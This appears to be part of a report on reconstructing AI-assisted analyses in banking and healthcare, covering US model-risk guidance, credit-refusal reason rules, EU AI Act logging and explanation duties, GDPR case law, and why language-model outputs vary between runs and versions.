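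On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new version with a covering letter, SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the model-risk booklet in its examiners' handbook. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based.

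The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge and the main parts of validation. The table compares the passages that matter most to someone who has to reconstruct how a model was used.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions | "Adequate" documentation supports risk management and continuity |
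| Who validates | Generally people who neither developed nor use the model | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| List of models | Banks should maintain one | Common industry practice |
| Banks | All that the agencies' guidance covered, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

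The documentation row shows the largest loss for auditability. Under SR 11-7, a stranger had to be able to understand the model from its documentation, which is much like the auditor's test. The 2026 text drops that test but still describes validation as including a written assessment of the model's design, assumptions, judgements and choice of data, so a bank that validates a model well will produce much of the same material.

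How much a bank should do depends on a model's materiality, which the guidance defines by the model's purpose and by how much its output affects the business. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The guidance also covers vendor models, even though the vendor may not share its code, data or methods. The bank should still learn how such a model was designed and how well it performs, and document any changes made to suit the bank's needs.

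The agencies also said that the new guidance isn't binding and that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. The one exception is that they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), the OCC and the FDIC gave that phrase a binding definition for the first time in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, while the Federal Reserve adopted comparable standards through guidance. An examiner who finds a poorly documented model therefore has to connect the problem to that definition or to a breach of law, and can't rely on the model guidance alone.

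This guidance doesn't cover the net debt ratio. Its 2026 definition of a model includes only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, so dividing 3.6 by 1.2 doesn't count. The guidance also doesn't cover the assistant that found the figures, because footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance can still apply to the ratio if the ratio is used as an input to a model. Many banks use statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and debt relative to earnings is an obvious input. The guidance covers these models and counts input quality among the factors that determine their risk. If the assistant used adjusted EBITDA for one company and unadjusted EBITDA for an identical one, the model would receive ratios of 3.0 and 3.6 and rate the second company as riskier. A bank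 that validated the default model without checking the assistant would miss the cause of the difference.

### Generative AI outside the guidance

The footnote that excludes generative AI also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to address the risks of generative AI even if rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* emphasizes the burden on bankers, who have to work out many of the answers themselves, especially about agents.

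In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Such a request collects comments and sets no rules, so any joint guidance based on the replies is probably some way off.

The OCC moved first on its own, issuing a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order published in October, the US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary tools such as the debt-ratio assistant. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

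The framework has 16 components, one of which is "Documentation & Auditability". Examiners are to consider what could happen if a system fails, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that reasoning, an assistant that drafts a credit memo for an analyst to check would need fairly light controls. Letting the same assistant refuse every company with a ratio above 2.5 would require much stronger controls, even though the calculation would be identical.

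Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may look for. Before deployment, a bank may document what the system is and is not for, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review them. Data governance may extend to the system's prompts, outputs and logs. The framework also distinguishes between a person who approves each output before use, such as an analyst who checks every ratio for a memo, and one who monitors the system and can intervene, such as a manager who watches error rates and can switch the assistant off. The manager may never see the ratio that led to a particular refusal.

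Morrison Foerster stress that none of this creates enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. The framework is useful to a bank because it shows which questions an examiner may ask. The OCC applied a small part of the approach to itself. It disclosed in a footnote that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content, but it did not name the system or the person.

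Examiners were already asking about AI before the framework appeared. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. By October, they were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. Many of those banks are well below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance, so the state material may affect them more.

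The UK's guidance and Singapore's proposed guidelines are wider in scope than the US guidance. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with approval to use internal models for their capital requirements. The statement defines models to include methods with qualitative outputs and does not exclude generative AI, so a system that writes credit assessments can count as a model if it meets the rest of the definition. A bank that operates in both the UK and the US might therefore have to include the debt-ratio assistant in its UK model inventory, even though the US guidance leaves it out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would cover all types of financial institutions and explicitly include generative AI and agents.

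### Reasons for refusing credit

The rules so far concern evidence for supervisors and auditors, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give applicants a right to learn why they were refused credit. A lender that refuses a consumer's completed application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. This adverse-action notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the required credit score.

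Businesses also have a right to reasons, but if a company had revenue of more than $1 million in the previous year, the lender must give written reasons only if the company asks for them in writing within 60 days of being notified. This rule covers the company in the debt example, which has EBITDA of $1.2 billion. If it asks, the bank can answer that the company's debt is too high relative to its earnings. The bank doesn't have to add that the company would have qualified with $0.6 billion less debt, because the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

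However, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to and accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. When a lender uses a credit score, it can cite only factors in the score, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

The commentary also describes ways to find the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark. Suppose a lender's scoring system has three factors and a pass mark of 200, and a car loan applicant scores 150.

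| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit card limits in use | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Payment history | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Suppose a lender's scoring system refuses a loan mainly because of the share of card limits in use, and secondly because of the length of the credit history. The lender then has a language model write the refusal letter from the application. The application shows that the applicant started a new job seven months ago, and the model gives short time in current employment as the reason for the refusal. Lenders often refuse people for this reason, the fact is true, and the model could cite the line of the application where it appears. But this lender's system doesn't score employment, so the letter gives a false reason and breaches the rule. It could also lead the applicant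 to wait a year in the new job when paying down a credit card would have helped more.

The lender can fix this kind of error fairly simply by calculating the principal reasons from the score first, using the language model only to put them into words, and checking each letter against the calculated list. The lender then has a record, independent of the letter, of why it refused the loan.

No such list exists when the language model itself recommends the refusal. The lender can ask the model why, but the answer is newly generated text that may not describe what produced the recommendation. Rerunning the model with one fact changed may give some evidence of what mattered, although the recommendation can also vary by chance between runs.

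Giving a loan officer the final decision solves the problem only if the officer actually makes it. When a person decides by judgement, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. An officer who reads the file and refuses the loan because of high card balances can honestly state that reason, whatever the model recommended. An officer who accepts the model's recommendation without opening the file has reviewed no such factors, but the log would record human approval in both cases.

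The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on giving reasons. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity to excuse not giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that they can't tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. Circulars are easy to withdraw, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Whatever weight the two circulars still carry, a lender gains little from treating them as void, because the Act and the regulation require specific reasons, and the official commentary requires those reasons to be the actual ones.

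An actual reason can also be a mistaken one. Suppose the assistant had overlooked $0.7 billion of the company's cash. The correct ratio would be:

(4.2 − 1.3) / 1.2 ≈ 2.4

The company would have been under the bank's limit of 2.5, but the bank refused it because the credit memo said 3.0. A notice giving the reason as "debt too high relative to earnings" would accurately describe why the bank said no and would comply with Regulation B. The company might spot the mistake from that reason alone, because it knows its own accounts. A consumer refused over a misread bank statement would be less likely to spot it, since the notice doesn't have to include the figure.

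Finding such a mistake later requires the information that the bank used. Under Regulation B, lenders must keep the application and any other written or recorded information used in evaluating it. On an ordinary reading, that includes a generated summary or ratio that an analyst relied on. Lenders must keep these records for 25 months for consumers. For a company with more than $1 million in revenue, the period can be as short as 60 days after the notice, but it extends to 12 months if the company asks in writing for the reasons or for the bank to keep the records.

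## What does European law require in both sectors?

The European Union (EU) covers hospitals and banks with one statute, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. Most of its duties on logs, documentation and oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, including refusals of credit.

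### How credit and medical AI become high-risk

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A bank that builds and uses its own assistant is both a provider and a deployer.

Credit assessment is high-risk because it is among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, to which Article 6(2) refers. Point 5(b) of the list covers AI intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals, not companies) or set their credit score, except AI for detecting financial fraud. An assistant that assesses sole traders or applicants for car loans is therefore high-risk.

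A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A system that copies salaries from payslips into a form might qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects of someone's life, so a system that rates an applicant's reliability would not qualify. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment and register the system.

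Medical software becomes high-risk through product law. Article 6(1) of the AI Act covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), treats software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent certifier, called a notified body, takes part in the assessment of devices in class IIa and above.

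The apixaban assistant would almost certainly be a high-risk device in the EU because it suggests a dose for a particular patient. EU device law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose basis a clinician can review, so showing the label and the creatinine result would not change the assistant's status.

### What falls outside both categories

The net debt ratio falls outside because the borrower is a company. The same goes for an assistant that summarises annual reports for a research note, or one that extracts payment terms from an audit client's leases.

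Hospital software that only stores, transmits or reformats records is generally not a medical device. Clinical summaries are harder to classify because their status depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. A tool that shortens a discharge letter for filing is probably not a device, but one that also flags declining kidney function and suggests a lower dose has a medical purpose. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in July 2026.

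If a doctor pastes a chart into a general-purpose chatbot, the chatbot doesn't become a medical device, because its maker never intended it for medical use. But under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a restriction and used a general-purpose assistant to score consumers would have all the provider's duties but no right under that provision to the vendor's documentation.

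The table shows how the Act treats four of these uses.

| Use | Status under the AI Act | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a consumer's loan application | High-risk, listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Suggesting an apixaban dose | High-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Calculating a company's debt ratio | Not high-risk | None |
| Shortening a discharge letter for filing | Probably not high-risk | None |

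Tools outside the high-risk categories still come under Article 4, which already applies. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses such as credit assessment were due to begin. Lawmakers postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for regulated products by a year because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

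Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time. That is fair for the duties in Articles 12 to 14, which the Omnibus left almost unchanged. But the delay has a lasting effect because Article 111(2) exempts any high-risk system on the market before the relevant date until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system after that date.

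A credit assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs that the Act requires of one launched a month later. Vendors often replace the language models in their products. A new model might well count as a significant change, but the Omnibus doesn't specify this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change significantly, which may affect public hospitals.

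Medical AI could still leave this regime. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which includes the medical device rules, but apply to manufacturers of Section B products only through the product's own legislation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would revise the device rules and move them to Section B. The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so August 2028 remains the date for medical devices. If the proposal passes, a hospital's right to logs and instructions from its vendor will depend on what lawmakers write into device law.

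The Commission can also narrow these duties. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to the products concerned. Those articles include the vendor's duties on logging, instructions and oversight, but not the hospital's duties as a deployer, which are in Article 26.

### Logs, instructions and human oversight

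Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the input data behind a match and the people who verified it. Logs for a credit or medical system must give traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the provider has to work out what that means.

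Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and known limitations, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The instructions must also help the deployer interpret the output and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. Much of this resembles the FDA's list for decision support, but in Europe it will be mandatory. The information goes to the hospital or bank, so a doctor may not see it unless the hospital passes it on.

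Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough. Over-reliance also depends on how a system presents its advice and on working conditions, but the Act places most of the responsibility on providers, who don't control working conditions. A vendor could warn doctors about automation bias on every screen, and a doctor with four minutes per patient might still accept the apixaban dose without checking for itraconazole. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical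 standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

### How long to keep the logs

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs as part of their financial-services documentation. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market.

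Six months would be too short for the patient who has a bleed six months after the order, because a hospital that kept the log only for the minimum period might have deleted it before anyone investigates. After nine months, the investigator might have a full technical description of the assistant but no record of what it did for this patient. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" suggests a longer period for a drug that patients take for years, but the Act doesn't specify one.

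### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

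The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. An applicant for a car loan would have it, but the apixaban patient would not, because the assistant is high-risk as a device and isn't on the list. Annex III does list emergency triage software, so the right covers that medical use.

The starting date of the right in Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A consumer refused a loan today would still struggle to use the right. The rule that makes a system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, and Article 111(2) exempts systems on the market before then, including every credit system now in use, unless their design later changes significantly. The better reading is probably that nobody can enforce the right before December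 2027.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

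A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, and it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had told her too little, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, considered the existing information sufficient.

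CK went back to court, where an expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court said she needed the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

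The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

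This standard is more useful to the applicant than to the auditor. An auditor could use the formula and the intervals to recalculate the score, but most applicants would learn nothing from them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, a kind of counterfactual that US lenders don't have to give.

Because of the word "actually", the company had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the favourable one CK received. CK could also use her general right of access to obtain the credit profile, because data that a company generates about someone can be personal data.

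Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to information that contains other people's personal data. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that member states can't decide the outcome in advance.

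### A language model that drafts the assessment

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a €9,000 car loan. A language model reads her application and six months of bank statements, then drafts an assessment that recommends refusal because of unstable income. A loan officer approves the draft.

Her right under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* depends on whether this was an automated decision, which the GDPR defines as one based solely on automated processing. In the earlier *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that a credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. That reasoning could extend to a drafted recommendation, although it isn't a score and the same bank produces and uses it. The draft is arguably the decision if officers approve 99% of drafts within a minute, but the right probably doesn't apply if the officer reads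 the statements and forms an independent view.

Article 86 would help in that second situation, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output even when a person makes them. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives consumers a right to an explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

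If the GDPR right applies, the bank has to explain what the model actually did. Disclosing the model's billions of parameters would be inadequate for the same reason as disclosing the formula. The draft's wording is easy to understand, but "unstable income" may not be what led the model to recommend refusal, and asking the model why wouldn't establish whether it was.

The bank could instead test the recommendation by changing the data. It might run the original file 20 times and get 18 refusals, then replace the irregular salary payments with regular ones of the same total and get 3 refusals in 20 runs. The bank could then tell the applicant, with evidence, that regular payments would probably have changed the result. If the second test also gave 18 refusals, the stated reason would look wrong, and the bank would need to find another. A court might accept a statement based on such tests,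 although the Court of Justice was discussing a conventional score and has not ruled on language models.

These tests work only if the bank has kept the input and can still run the same model with the same instructions. The bank must also say which personal data it used, which is difficult when the input included every transaction from six months of spending. This would be much easier if the bank had given the model only income, existing debts and missed payments.

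The applicant could probably obtain the draft too, since it contains personal data that the bank generated about her. If the bank claimed that its instructions to the model were a trade secret, it would have to show them to the authority or court. If a vendor owns the model, the bank needs a contract that lets it supply the vendor's information as well. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have such written agreements with their suppliers.

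None of this helps the company with the net debt ratio, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. Under US law, the company could at least ask for written reasons.

### Keeping evidence and minimising data

The GDPR requires organisations to process no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A log detailed enough to reconstruct the car loan assessment would contain the applicant's bank statements, which might reveal her medical bills, union dues and religious donations. A hospital that stored everything its assistant read would create a second copy of part of each patient's chart, which could also be breached.

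The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The Omnibus confirms that, with narrow exceptions, the Act doesn't affect the GDPR. But the GDPR sets no retention period in months, so an organisation can't tell whether it overrides the six-month minimum just by looking up a number.

A bank can argue that it needs to keep its logs for six months because the AI Act will require it, and for longer because customers may bring claims. This is a good argument for keeping a log but a weaker one for copying whole bank statements into it, since Article 12 doesn't list them as required contents. A better reason to keep the inputs is that the bank can't explain or defend the refusal without them, but this applies only while the applicant can still challenge the decision.

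Checking one person's result can also require other people's data. The expert in CK's case wanted a year of scores calculated by the same rule. Under the Court's procedure, a judge can examine such data without showing it to the applicant, but only if the company still has it.

Bias testing creates a sharper conflict. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. They must record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor two years later can read those reasons and any saved results, but can't repeat the test on the same data.

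Organisations can reduce the conflict by setting different retention periods for different records. The model version and the instructions usually contain no personal data, so a bank can keep them for years and delete the bank statements sooner. A hospital can log a reference to the creatinine result instead of a copy, provided the chart preserves the value the assistant read. If the laboratory later corrects the result and the record system overwrites the old one, the reference will lead the investigator to a value the assistant did not read.

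## What must be logged to reconstruct an analysis later?

To reconstruct an analysis, a hospital or bank needs a record of what the system received, what it produced and what people did with the output. The legal duties in both sectors mainly concern this record, rather than the separate ability to produce the same output again. A broker-dealer must be able to re-create the research note it published, and an auditor must keep a file that lets a newcomer follow the work, but neither has to get the same output by running the model again.

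*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) takes a stricter view, stating that regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs. However, the international guidance it cites calls only for "consistent and traceable" decisions. Rerunning an analysis is still useful for testing what influenced a decision, as in the car loan example.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

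The most familiar cause is the random draw that picks each token. A setting called temperature controls it. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a ratio of 3.0 (with adjusted EBITDA) and 0.3 to 3.6 (unadjusted), treating each number as one token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of 3.0 is:

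0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but users can't always choose this setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* (version dated 21 October 2026) lists temperature among the parameters the company removed from its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. A request that sets it now returns an error.

Even at temperature 0, answers can vary because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first sum loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a different batch size, the software may split its sums differently, which changes the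 rounding and slightly shifts the probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

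The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later cut the slowdown to about 34%. A bank that runs its own model could accept that slowdown, but *GYROval* (2026) reports that vendors currently don't guarantee identical output from the models they host.

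Both Feynman answers are true, so a difference in wording need not matter. Rounding may matter more when the model could plausibly choose either of two definitions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The choice between 3.0 and 3.6 in the example falls in that range.

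### Changes to the model

A vendor can also change which model a name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publicly list which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the companies lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one in the company's published safety evaluation.

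Such changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5 reversed between two tests run two months apart under the same API name.

Requesting a dated model version helps, although the software and hardware that run it can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. With each answer, OpenAI returned a "fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced it. Each of the four dated versions returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated.

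A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean a new model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested for changes more directly in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models and compared the probabilities of the first token returned. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, but none among OpenAI's 19 models, which included one of the dated versions in the fingerprint study. The two studies covered different months, but they suggest that OpenAI can change its configuration without much effect on the output. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A bank that rents such a model from a host therefore gets less stability than one that runs its own copy.

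Eventually the vendor withdraws the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to it fail. It retired the 29 September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months, on 30 November 2026. OpenAI will shut down an August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to a table quoted in the developer forum thread *Clarification needed*. A broker-dealer must keep its communications for three years and an auditor must keep the file for seven, so both will often hold records from models they can no longer run. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the parameters) of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again, but it has set no date.

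### Changes to the sources

The same model can also receive different text. If engineers split the documents into shorter passages or add a new annual report to the index, the search may return different pages for the same question.

A company may also correct its accounts. Suppose the borrower files an amended annual report that lowers EBITDA from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. A rerun would give:

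(4.2 − 0.6) / 1.1 ≈ 3.3

The original report gave 3.0, which is within the loan agreement's limit of 3.25, but the rerun would suggest that the analyst had missed a breach. A corrected creatinine result could similarly change the apixaban dose. Neither correction makes the earlier analysis wrong given the information available at the time. An investigator needs the old figure to tell whether an error came from the analysis or from its data.

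### How much do answers vary in financial tasks?

Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three tasks: using retrieval to answer questions from bank filings, writing SQL database queries, and summarising information for clients. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in all, and counted how many outputs were identical.

| Model | Questions on filings, temperature 0 | Questions on filings, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 |
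|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 25% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The study has too little evidence for its conclusion that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suit regulated work and that the 120-billion-parameter model does not. With 16 runs, a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. The study also includes only one model of the largest size, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how IBM's cloud service ran that model. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice as large by changing the calculations, which suggests that size alone isn't the obstacle.

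Identical wording is also a strict test, so the study separately checked whether the citations matched and whether the numbers agreed within 5%. That tolerance could be too loose for a debt ratio, because it would treat 3.2 and 3.3 as the same answer, although only one is within the borrower's limit.

In one setup from *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data-quality problems three times each. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%.

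*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the exercise in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. Each model handled every case three times, and 570 of the 600 runs were in usable groups. On average, about 95% of GPT's runs and 94% of Claude's matched the most common decision for their case. Agreement fell to 51.5% for GPT and 45% for Claude when the comparison covered the tools, their inputs and their results. The lowest possible score with three runs is 33%, so the steps varied a great deal.

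Some of that variation was only in the wording of a free-text field. In one case, however, Claude called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs but phrased a search differently. One search found no history, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. Claude escalated the problem to a person every time. A log of the decisions, or even of the tool names, would not have shown the difference in evidence.

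### A complete log entry for the debt ratio

Suppose an analyst at the bank asks the assistant for the borrower's debt ratio. The table shows an invented log entry for this request, with the question each field answers.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Problem if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Analyst 4417, corporate lending | Who asked? | The bank doesn't know whom to interview |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:02:31 UTC | Which data existed then? | The answer could date from before or after an amended filing |
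| Prompt | "What is net debt to EBITDA for 2025?" | What did the analyst want? | A request for the lowest possible ratio would look neutral |
| System instructions | Version 12, with full text: use adjusted EBITDA, leave out leases | Which definitions did the bank set? | The bank's choice of definition looks like the model's |
| Model and version | Dated version in the request, and the name in the response | Which model wrote the answer? | The bank can't find other answers from a faulty version |
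| Settings | As sent: limit of 500 tokens, no temperature | How did the bank run the model? | A rerun may use other settings |
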